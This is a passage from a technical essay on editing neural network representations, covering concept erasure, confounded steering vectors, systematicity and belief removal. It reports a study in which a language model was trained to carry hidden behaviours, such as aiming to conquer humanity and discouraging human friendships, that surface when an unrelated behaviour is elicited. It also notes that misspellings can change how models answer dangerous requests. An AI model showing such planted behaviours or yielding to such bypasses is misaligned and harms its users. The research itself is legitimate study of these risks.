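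These small errors add up. If k other attributes are active at strength 1, their combined contribution to one readout has a mean square of k/d. In 4,000 dimensions, the typical error is 0.16 for 100 active attributes and 0.5 for 1,000. An edit that shifts k attributes at once causes errors of the same relative size in all the others. A non-linear readout can ignore anything below a threshold, but Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold also shrinks genuine signals. An edit that is harmless on a simple input may still push a readout over its threshold on one with many active attributes.

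Choosing the directions more carefully would barely lower the average overlap. Shi and colleagues show that for m directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the squared cosines over all ordered pairs must add up to at least m(m − d)/d. For a million attributes in 4,000 dimensions, the minimum mean is 0.000249, compared with 0.00025 for random directions. However, training can affect which attributes overlap. Attributes that rarely occur together can share a direction with little interference on ordinary inputs, but this may be bad for editing, since an edit often creates an unusual combination.

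An editor can still protect a chosen list of attributes by making the edit perpendicular to their readouts. If the n readouts are random directions in d dimensions, doing this while keeping the full effect on the target lengthens the edit by a factor of about 1/√(1 − n/d). In 4,000 dimensions, protecting 2,000 attributes makes the edit 41 per cent longer, and protecting 3,000 doubles its length. Protecting a few dozen adds almost no length, so an editor who can name what must not change can manage interference from random overlap. Related attributes, such as flattery and warmth, are unlikely to overlap randomly, and the factor for those may be much larger.

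### What the examples have in common

So far the editor has known the right direction. In practice researchers estimate it, usually as the difference between two group averages, and the result includes everything else that differs between the groups. Suppose that 80 per cent of the flattering responses are long, compared with 30 per cent of the plain ones. If activations are exactly additive, then

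difference of averages = [term(flattering) − term(plain)] + 0.5 × [term(long) − term(short)]

because the groups differ by 50 percentage points in how often they are long. Steering against this vector will make responses shorter as well as less flattering. Collecting more examples of the same kind won't help, since the second part doesn't shrink with the size of the sample. The editor has to balance length across the groups, or use pairs that differ only in flattery.

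Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for signs of a well-estimated vector. Their best measure divides the squared distance between the two group averages by the spread within the groups. Across six language models and 38 datasets, it had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered the model. In artificial activations that they built in superposition with a known true direction, the measure tracked how well the estimate matched that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91) and was unrelated to how much the stored directions overlapped. In their set-up, then, estimation error mattered more than overlap. But the other attributes in these artificial activations varied independently of the target. A confound that varies with the target, such as length, would push the averages apart and could raise the score, so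 a high score does not rule out a contaminated vector. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the similar point that a steering vector that works reliably may still mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut in the data.

Real activations add a further error, because they are only partly additive. If red squares have an interaction of their own, the swap leaves it in place and fails to supply the one for blue squares:

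error = interaction(red, square) − interaction(blue, square)

Even a small interaction can change the output a great deal if a later layer depends on it, and the experiments with nouns and verbs suggest that a later layer might.

### Erasing an attribute

Instead of changing an attribute's value, an editor can try to make it unreadable. Belrose and colleagues (2023) give an exact solution for linear readouts in *LEACE*, which they call least-squares concept erasure. They prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at an attribute if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the attribute. A linear score averaged over a group equals the score of the group's average activation, so average scores can differ between groups only if their average activations do, and some linear classifier can exploit any such difference.

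Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance. It has three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Remove the component along the direction that separates the group averages.
3. Undo the rescaling.

Suppose activations have two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.5. The groups differ on average only in the first coordinate. The obvious edit sets that coordinate to zero, turning (x, y) into (0, y). LEACE produces (0.5y, y) instead. It keeps the part of the first coordinate that the second one predicts, which has the same average in every group. The mean squared change is 0.75 with LEACE and 1 with the obvious edit.

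Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies by erasing gender from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Linear classifiers could then only guess the gender, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The method removed 17 dimensions to erase information about 18 parts of speech, while an earlier technique removed 360 and still left some of that information behind.

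The proof covers only linear readouts. If one group lies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE has nothing to remove. Yet multiplying the two coordinates still separates the groups, giving 1 for the first and −1 for the second. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a curved boundary separates two groups of two points each after erasure.

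The leak is large in real activations. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to face pictures in four image networks, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. They scored readouts by the chance that a picture with the erased attribute ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the pictures used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new ones. A small non-linear network scored 0.86 to 0.90. A model's later layers are also non-linear, so they could in principle recover the attribute too, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

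Stronger erasers exist. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that, after erasure, three kinds of non-linear probe predicted gender from biographies only 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy on professions stayed at 73 to 75 per cent. This is good evidence that the erasure works against those probes and similar ones. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no one can guarantee erasure against every non-linear readout without knowing in detail how the data arose, because activations could hide the information as a cipher does.

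Erasing an attribute damages even linear readouts of other attributes correlated with it. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. A perfect linear readout would output 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, so its average output would be 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. LEACE makes such a readout impossible because it forces the two averages to be equal. In the experiment, the linear readout's score for detecting collapsed lungs dropped from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. A non-linear readout could still pick out the tubes among images with the same diagnosis, with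 a score of 0.771.

He and colleagues prove that some such conflict is unavoidable. If two attributes are correlated, no edit can keep a linear signal for the first while hiding the second from linear readouts both overall and among cases that share the same value of the first. So the editor has to decide what "removing the tube" means. A variant of LEACE that erased only the differences within each diagnosis kept the score for collapsed lungs at 0.865 and hid the tubes within diagnoses about as well as LEACE did (0.767). By design, it left in place the information about tubes that comes from the diagnosis itself.

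The same X-rays show that subtracting a confounded vector can do harm. One existing method looks up whether each image has a tube and subtracts the average difference between images with and without tubes. That difference is partly due to collapsed lungs, so the subtraction overcorrects and creates new differences between images with the same diagnosis. Across three networks, it made tubes easier for a non-linear readout to detect among images with the same diagnosis than they were before the edit, by 0.066 to 0.142.

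### One attribute, many behaviours

All the failures above are kinds of entanglement, in which the thing to be changed shares directions, readouts or examples with things to be kept. Better geometry or better data would reduce them. In functional coupling, by contrast, a single attribute drives several behaviours, so changing it changes them all. Suppose a model represents whether a user is a child, and this affects its vocabulary, the length of its answers and the topics it avoids. Even a perfect swap of "child" for "adult" will change all three, so it is the wrong edit for someone who wants only a richer vocabulary.

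Results from Belrose and colleagues suggest both problems. They used LEACE to erase part of speech at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model, and measured the model's error at predicting text in bits per byte. The error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, whereas erasing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left it at 0.69. An older, blunter method raised it to 3.24, and the additional error is probably collateral damage from that method's cruder geometry. Much of the rise under LEACE is what one would expect if predicting the next word depends on grammar almost everywhere.

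In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on two small language models, using sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features predicted only one attribute, but steering with the best feature for an attribute also changed the others. On average, its effect on the target was only 0.25 to 0.84 times its combined effect on the unrelated attributes, depending on the model and the autoencoder. Steering with two features together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. The researchers conclude that features can occupy separate subspaces and still lack separate functions. The additivity rules out interactions between the features, but it fits overlapping linear readouts as well as it fits functional coupling, since the effects in the two-direction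 example also add up. The main test also used extreme steering, at five times each feature's highest normal value.

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating functional coupling, because the researchers created the coupling themselves. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, on documents about invented characters that each had two unrelated behaviours. One character was an alien that studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Training alone brought out neither behaviour. The researchers then elicited the first behaviour, either with a prompt that didn't mention the second or by steering, and counted how often the second appeared. Finally, they applied the correction from the two-direction example, removing the steering vector's component along the second behaviour's direction.

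| Behaviour elicited | Behaviour that came with it | Prompt | Steering | Steering, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 56% | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Aiming to conquer humanity | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging human friendships | 45% | 70% | 60% |

Neither the prompts nor the steering brought out the second behaviour in a model that hadn't seen the documents. The steering figures are the highest from a search over layers and strengths and seem to be based on about ten answers each, so the differences between the last two columns mean little. Removing the overlap also protects only the estimated direction, which may differ from the one the network uses. The prompt column is therefore the strongest evidence. A prompt is an ordinary input, so replacing the activations with exactly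 those it produces would bring out the second behaviour just as often.

To separate the behaviours, an editor has to change the link between them in the weights. Hahm and colleagues trained the model against the second behaviour in advance, which required knowing which behaviour to look for, and fine-tuning the model on the first then no longer brought out the second at all.

### Additive activations from shared weights

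Even if the terms in an activation are perfectly separate, an editor can learn little from them about the weights that compute them. Suppose a network produces the activation (c, s), where c is colour and s is shape, each either 1 or −1. The attributes are additive and perpendicular. The network could compute them with one hidden unit for each, or with two units that hold c + s and c − s. Half the sum of those two units is c and half their difference is s, so both designs produce the same activation.

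Now delete the weight that carries colour into the first unit. In the first design this removes colour and leaves shape intact. In the second, the units hold s and c − s, and the activation becomes

(c/2, s − c/2)

Colour has lost half its strength and now also appears in the shape coordinate. The editor could remove colour cleanly by deleting its weights into both units, which gives (0, s), but could not tell from the activations that this is necessary.

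Large networks probably resemble the second design, because computing attributes takes more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues report a result by Adler and Shavit for a family of simple yes-or-no attributes. The width needed to store them grows only with the logarithm of their number, while the width needed to compute them in a fixed number of layers grows at least roughly with the square root of their number. A network that computes more attributes than it has hidden units must use some units for several attributes. Real units are also non-linear, so a repair that works for one combination of attributes may fail for another. Shi and colleagues also mention a tentative proposal by Olah and colleagues that the weights between attributes in superposition mix genuine computation with by-products of overlap, which would make it hard to tell which weights to change.

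### What a clean edit needs

An editor can check most of the conditions before relying on an edit:

- The editor has decided which changes should follow, including what to do about correlated attributes.
- The edit depends on the attribute's current value, or applies only to inputs that share the same starting value.
- The examples used to estimate the vector differ in the target attribute and are balanced in everything else.
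- The edited activation matches the one that a real input with the new value produces, and its length stays within the normal range.
- The edit leaves the readouts of a named list of protected attributes unchanged, including non-linear readouts.
- A prompt that asks for the new behaviour does not also bring out the unwanted one. If it does, the cause is probably functional coupling, and a better vector won't fix it.
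- Other behaviours stay the same on prompts that give them a chance to appear. Ong and colleagues test this at several steering strengths and record how fast each behaviour changes.
- For a change to weights, the checks cover inputs that have nothing to do with the target but may use the same units.

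## Does systematic behaviour require separable parts?

Testing activations takes effort and access to the model's internals, so it would help if behaviour alone could reveal separable parts. An argument from 1988 suggests that it can. People who can think one thought can reliably think its rearrangements, and according to the argument, only reusable parts in the mind could explain this ability.

### The argument from systematicity

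Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, defended the view that the mind manipulates symbols, roughly as a conventional computer does. Their target was connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with neural networks. Their argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic, meaning that a mind able to think some thoughts can also think their structural variants. Nobody can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.
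2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it. Someone who memorises a phrase book can learn one sentence without its variants, but native speakers are never in that position.
3. The explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements. Each part means roughly the same in both, and mental processes respond to the arrangement.
4. A network as such has no parts of this kind, because the only relation between its representations is that one causes another.
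5. A network therefore either leaves systematicity unexplained or merely implements a symbol system, in which case the symbol system does the explaining.

The parts in step 3 are literal parts, as the word "Mary" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary". A symbolic machine's record of that thought would likewise contain a symbol for Mary. The parts must also affect how the machine processes the record. It can infer P from any record of the form "P and Q" because of that form. In the simple network that Fodor and Pylyshyn compare it with, one unit stands for "A and B" and another stands for "A". Activity in the first triggers activity in the second, but neither unit contains the other. A distributed representation, which spreads each item over many units, doesn't change this, because the pieces of a pattern need not mean anything by themselves.

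One rule in the symbolic machine covers every conjunction, so editing that rule changes all the inferences at once. In the network, each inference has its own connection, so an editor could break one without affecting the others.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could store them as a list of four unanalysed items and still behave perfectly systematically, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four. An editor could easily change one sentence in the list without affecting the others. Making "a" refer to something else would require changing three entries, whereas a system with a symbol for "a" would need only one change.

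So systematic behaviour doesn't strictly require separable parts. For a real language, however, a list of sentences would be far too long to be practical. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe, so a network that copes with new sentences must be reusing something across sentences.

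### Symbols without systematicity

Aizawa (1997), in *Explaining Systematicity*, accepted that connectionism as such doesn't explain systematicity, but argued that the standard is so demanding that symbol systems fail it too. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that writes symbols on a tape. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reversed sentences. Although its sentences have genuine parts with stable meanings, the machine can't represent Mary loving John.

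A defender of symbols must add the assumption that any name may fill any position to rule out such machines. A connectionist could add a similar assumption about networks. Aizawa compares both moves to Ptolemy's astronomy, which could explain why Mercury and Venus always appear near the Sun only by adding a special rule that tied their motions to it. In Copernicus's system, the same fact follows from the layout of the orbits.

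Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that symbol systems are systematic by default, because excluding the reversed sentences makes the grammar more complicated. This is a reasonable point about which theory is simpler, but it doesn't refute Aizawa's logical point that a system can have perfectly separable parts and still fail to recombine them. Unsystematic behaviour therefore doesn't prove that there are no separable parts to edit.

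### Which colour goes with which shape?

A network that adds up separate terms faces a more basic difficulty, the binding problem, which affects scenes with two objects as well as sentences. The sum

red + square + blue + circle

is the same for a red square and a blue circle as for a blue square and a red circle. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a version of this against representing thoughts as sets of features. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both have John and Bill as agents and Mary and Sally as the people loved or hated. A separate feature for every combination would tell them apart, but the number of features would explode.

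Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a repair, which he began as a response to their paper. He describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. He binds each filler to its role by multiplying their vectors in the way Zhang and McCoy later did, every entry by every entry. He then adds up these tensor products, written ⊗. If shapes are the roles and colours the fillers, the first scene becomes

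activation = red ⊗ square + blue ⊗ circle

Let red = (1, 0, 0), blue = (0, 1, 0) and green = (0, 0, 1), and let square = (1, 0) and circle = (0.6, 0.8). The activation consists of six numbers, which are easiest to read as a grid:

| | First role entry | Second role entry |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Green | 0 | 0 |

For a blue square and a red circle, the red and blue rows would change places, so the two scenes no longer look alike.

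To recover the square's colour, one needs the dual of the square's role vector, which is a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. Duals exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Here the dual for the square is (1, −0.75) and the dual for the circle is (0, 1.25). The dot products of the three rows with the square's dual are

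- red: 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.75) = 1
- blue: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.75) = 0
- green: 0

The result is (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the vector for red. To make the square green, an editor adds (green − red) ⊗ square, which moves the 1 from the red row to the green row. The grid is now identical to the one for a green square and a blue circle, so the replacement is exact even though the roles overlap.

A readout that uses the role vectors instead of their duals gives different answers. The vectors below list the amounts of red, blue and green.

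| Colour of | Readout | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Dual | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Circle | Dual | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Square | Plain dot product | (1, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.6, 1) |
| Circle | Plain dot product | (0.6, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0.6) |

In the plain readout, the circle has lost some red and gained some green, although nobody edited the circle. Smolensky proves that the size of this change depends on the cosine between the role vectors, which is 0.6 here, and on their relative lengths. An editor who used the plain readout to decide what to remove would also mistakenly subtract 0.6 of blue from the square along with the red, leaving the square with green minus 0.6 of blue.

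The exact method needs linearly independent role vectors, and a space of d dimensions holds at most d of them, so a network with more than d roles will have some leakage. Each role can also hold only one filler, so if shapes are the roles, a red square beside a blue square would again produce a mixture.

The choice of roles also matters. If the roles were "colour" and "shape", the two original scenes would have the same fillers in the same roles and would be confused again. Smolensky gives an equivalent example with pairs of letters. If the roles are "first" and "second", the pairs ab and cd together have the same representation as ad and cb together. He avoids this by defining a letter's role by its neighbour, much as the grid defines a colour's role by its shape.

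### Do the parts have to be causes?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) objected that the grid does not actually contain these constituents. It contains six activity levels, and only those levels affect the rest of the network. "Red" and "square" are vectors that a theorist uses to describe the levels. By contrast, a symbol on a tape is present whenever the sentence containing it is present, and can act as a cause. Smolensky had conceded part of this in an earlier paper, *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, noting that the analyst, and not necessarily the network, builds complex representations from simple ones.

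They also demanded more than an example of a systematic network. According to Hadley, a cognitive scientist at Simon Fraser University, their argument rests on a principle of nomological necessity, which requires systematicity to follow from the laws governing the system. A network can be wired to represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" or only the first, so building one that represents both doesn't meet this requirement. Hadley doubted that any connectionist system of the time would fare better than Smolensky's if the argument was right.

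The objection matters little for edits to activations, because an exact swap is clean whether or not the vector for green counts as a cause in its own right. It matters more for edits to weights, because a network could produce perfect tensor products and then respond to each combination through different weights, with no single set of weights handling "red" wherever it occurred. An editor could then replace red in one activation, but couldn't change how the network treats red in general by altering the weights in one place.

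The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1990 that Fodor and Pylyshyn had recognised only concatenative compositionality, in which the whole contains its parts, as a sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only reliable procedures for building the whole from the parts and for getting the parts back. For example, every word of a text can be recovered from a compressed file, even though the word may not appear anywhere in the file.

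An editor can overwrite a word in an ordinary text file. In a compressed file, altering the stored bytes directly may corrupt much else, so the safe way is to decompress the text, change the word and compress it again. Tensor products are also functional codes, but they are easier to edit than most because the whole is a sum. An editor can replace one term with another by adding the difference between them, without decoding the rest. A probe that recovers a part from an activation shows at most that the decoding step exists, and doesn't show that subtracting a vector will change only that part.

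### A network that practised recombination

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning tasks. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to translate invented words into rows of coloured discs. Some words named a colour, and others named an operation such as "repeat three times". Each training item contained a few examples from a new miniature language and a question about it. In the tests, one colour word appeared only by itself in the examples, and the network had to combine it with the operations. The network's weights stayed fixed, so it had to work out the rules from the examples it was given.

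Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. They kept the examples and generated 100 new questions in the same language. The network answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment of words to meanings, and 25 under none. It failed on some questions that were very similar to ones it could answer. For example, it could handle the equivalent of "blue surround blue after blue thrice", but it gave the intended answer to "red surround blue after blue thrice" (three blue discs, then red, blue, red) in only 46 per cent of assignments. This rose to 64 per cent when the researchers shuffled the examples. Accepting a second plausible way of grouping the words raises the two figures to 70 and 86 per cent.

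Details that should have been irrelevant also affected accuracy. With the examples in their original order, accuracy on the same phrase was 62 per cent when the new colour was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow. The network had practised operations that produced two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat something once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new versions without operations of length four, those versions could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although they had practised operations of length three and five.

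Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that the original tests were less novel than they looked. If the particular words and colours are ignored, 179 of the 200 test languages used combinations of rules that had already occurred in training. In some of the languages in their retest, the network answered only about half of the questions correctly, and in one of these it confused "twice" with "thrice".

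Neither critique examined the network's activations, but the near misses suggest that "surround" doesn't make the same contribution in every phrase. An editor who changed how the network handles the word in one phrase could not assume the change would carry over to another. But these failures come from one small network and are weak evidence about what much larger models can do.

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) defends a more favourable view. It points out that people are imperfectly systematic too, and that networks trained this way reproduce human errors better than purely symbolic models do. Large language models combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in training. Even with GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67 per cent of generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared. The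 paper also lists remaining gaps. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, and a misspelling or a change of capitalisation can alter how a language model responds to a dangerous request.

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that symbol systems may describe the problem that people and networks solve, while the processes inside both only approximate those systems. If so, we can't safely infer symbolic parts from systematic behaviour in either people or machines. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree with them about how well networks have done, but also hold that behaviour can't show whether a system has symbolic parts, since even the four-item list behaves systematically.

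### Looking for the parts directly

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, separate the two questions. Behavioural systematicity means getting new combinations right, and representational systematicity means having internal representations that recombine. They argue that researchers often test the first and draw conclusions about the second. Studies in their survey show how the two can come apart:

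- A network trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan was excellent at predicting the next turn, but its implied street map contained impossible roads. When the researchers forced it to take detours, it produced far fewer valid routes.
- Another network solved familiar tasks, and a probe could recover the underlying variables from its activations. It still failed on new combinations until the researchers added a second network that took the recovered variables as its input.
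- Several networks did poorly on a test of translating sentences into logical formulas. They did much better after other researchers changed the format of the formulas without changing their meaning.

In the first case good performance hid a faulty representation, in the second the network had the parts but didn't use them, and in the third the problem lay partly in the test.

There is some direct evidence that language models bind attributes to entities. Unlike the single grid, they keep a separate activation for each token, so they don't have to fit a whole scene into one sum, but they still have to record which items belong together. Vegner and colleagues describe work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that sufficiently large models do this with "binding vectors". But the sentences in that work had subjects and objects that could not sensibly swap places, so it is unclear whether the mechanism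 supports the reversals that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

Other mechanisms are reusable but fragile. Griffiths and colleagues discuss a circuit, a group of cooperating components, that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some components detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one. Small changes to the grammar break the circuit as a whole, though researchers have found similar components in other tasks and languages. Griffiths and colleagues also describe "function vectors", which researchers extract from a model's activations while it works through a few examples of a task. Inserting the vector for antonyms into a new context can make the model produce antonyms without any examples.

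The study by Zhang and McCoy is still the closest match to the worked example. Its sums combined tensor products of words and grammatical roles. They successfully replaced one subject with another, which shows that an editor can swap at least some role-bound parts, although only in very simple sentences.

Systematic behaviour over a wide range of new combinations is good evidence that a network reuses something, because the network cannot have memorised them all, but it is weak evidence that an editor can change that thing without changing anything else. The theorem of Uselis and colleagues would justify that stronger conclusion only under strict assumptions. Otherwise, the editor has to test it by replacing the supposed part in many contexts and checking that the parts combined with it stay the same.

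Reuse also makes targeted editing harder, because a part that serves many contexts creates functional coupling between them, and an edit meant for one can affect the others. The systematicity argument concerns which thoughts a mind can have, not which ones it believes. Someone who can think both that John loves Mary and that Mary loves John may believe only the first, so even perfect systematicity does not settle whether beliefs can change one at a time.

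## Can a distributed network gain or lose one belief at a time?

People ordinarily assume that someone can gain or lose one belief at a time. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. The story is a little odd but makes sense. They argue that it would make no sense for a distributed network, which spreads each piece of knowledge over many weights and uses each weight for many pieces. If they are right, a single belief in such a network is not a separate thing that an editor could remove.

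### Henry's keys and two small networks

The argument starts from propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs and desires are separate, meaningful states that act as causes. They are separate because a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. They are meaningful because each has a content, such as that the keys are in the refrigerator, and its effects depend on that content. A belief or desire can also have an effect on one occasion and none on another. If Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her assistant, and goes to her office, where she can do both, common sense assumes that there is a fact about which desire caused her to go, even though either would have been enough.

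Older models of memory store each belief separately. A semantic network, for example, is a diagram in which each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. To remove the proposition that cats have paws, one deletes its node and links. One can also trace a search through the diagram to see whether it reached a particular node.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a neural network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each proposition as a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They trained Network B the same way, but added a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have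 eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular set of differences corresponded to the extra proposition.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks of this kind turn out to be the best account of human memory, and not just of the hardware beneath it, then nothing in the mind matches the common-sense idea of a belief, and beliefs don't exist. They took no position on whether the networks are the best account. A critic can accept the conditional claim and argue instead that, because people obviously have beliefs, the networks must be poor models of people. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to like that argument.

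### An edit that changes four weights

The comparison between the two networks shows that retraining changed many weights, but it is weak evidence about whether a small edit could have had the same effect. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would probably differ throughout as well. Even from identical starting weights, ordinary training does not minimize the number of weights it changes.

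In this case a small edit does exist, and one can find it from the published input codes:

| Proposition | Animal (inputs 1–8) | Property (inputs 9–16) |
|---|---|---|
| Fish have fins | 11110000 | 00001100 |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 |

Each hidden unit adds up the weights from the inputs that are on, and its activity depends on the total. The two propositions share the inputs for fish and input 13. They differ in that "fins" adds the weight from input 14, while "eggs" adds the weights from inputs 9 and 10. The totals are therefore equal if the editor sets

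w₉ = w₁₄ − w₁₀

at each hidden unit. Network A then responds to "Fish have eggs" exactly as it does to "Fish have fins", and answers "true". The edit changes four of the network's 68 weights. Inputs 9 and 10 are off for all sixteen original propositions, so none of those answers moves at all. The edited network also rejects "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs", because it rejects the same claims about fins.

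This was an easy case, because the new word came with inputs that nothing else used. Making the network forget an old proposition is harder. Take "Cats have fleas". Adding and subtracting the codes digit by digit gives

cats have fleas = cats have fur + dogs have fleas − dogs have fur

The totals at each hidden unit obey the same equation. Changing the weights into the hidden units therefore can't alter their response to "Cats have fleas" without altering their response to at least one of the other three. Changing the weights from the hidden units to the output isn't an easy alternative, since those weights affect the answer to every proposition. An editor would have to let the other responses shift and hope that the answers stayed the same. Such an edit may exist, but finding it means checking every other proposition.

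### Could beliefs be somewhere other than the weights?

Ramsey and colleagues respond to several objections they raise against their own argument, including that the network may store propositions separately in some way nobody has noticed. A word processor, for example, can scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system could still erase only that sentence. They concede that discovering such a storage scheme in the network would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics need to show that one is likely.

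Gary Cottrell and Adrian Cussins, among others, suggested that a belief could instead be a pattern of activation, such as the one "Dogs have fur" produces across the four hidden units. The objection is that beliefs last, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing the proposition. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern when it receives the input. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last, but deny that they can act separately. If Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running, he could infer from either fact that the butler is lying about where he spent the night. On the commonsense view, he may have used only one of them. Ramsey and colleagues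 argue that nothing in Network A would count as one disposition contributing to an answer while another did not.

The proposal about dispositions is more useful for editing networks than this reply implies. An editor usually wants to change a disposition, such as the tendency to answer "true" to one question and its rewordings. We can test whether that disposition can change without changing others, whatever we decide to call a belief.

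Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that Ramsey and colleagues give no reason why a representation must occupy a separate part of a network to be a separate cause. A representation spread over many weights could still have effects of its own. Egan compares it to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause of the disease, although the chemical structure that realises it may be of no special interest to biochemists. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't help much with editing a network, since a state can be a distinct cause and still be very hard to change on its own.

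Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, present a network as a counterexample. They take the argument to assume that whenever some units and connections are active, every representation stored in them is active too, which is false of their network. According to Egan, one can add or delete a single distributed representation in it. Ramsey replied that no part of their model is both truly distributed and causally separate. The same objection applies to the four-weight edit, which worked because input 9 was used for no other proposition.

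The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test that doesn't require beliefs to be separate parts of the network: a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, objects that the test fails when another cause would have produced the same action. Clouseau may have relied on his belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Likewise, a model's answer may survive the removal of one belief because another supports it, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the edit failed. Stich also came to doubt his earlier conclusion about beliefs, arguing that "beliefs don't exist" probably has no definite truth conditions, but the question about editing doesn't depend on that conclusion.

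### Learning to add two

Ramsey and colleagues report the further objection that people can learn one fact at a time. When someone tells Henry where the keys are, he remembers without having to rehearse everything else he knows. Ramsey and colleagues' networks, however, learned all their propositions together. Around the same time, psychologists were studying what happens when a network learns in stages.

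McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on 17 sums that involve adding one, until it got them all right. They then trained it on 17 sums that involve adding two, without repeating the first set. Accuracy on the first set fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent after five trials, 1 per cent after ten and zero after 15. People also forget old associations when they learn conflicting ones, but they forgot gradually in the human memory experiments that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison. This sudden forgetting in networks became known as catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

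French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, blames the overlap between representations, and the arithmetic of training shows why. Under the delta rule, a simple training rule described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, each weight changes by

learning rate × error × activity of the sending unit

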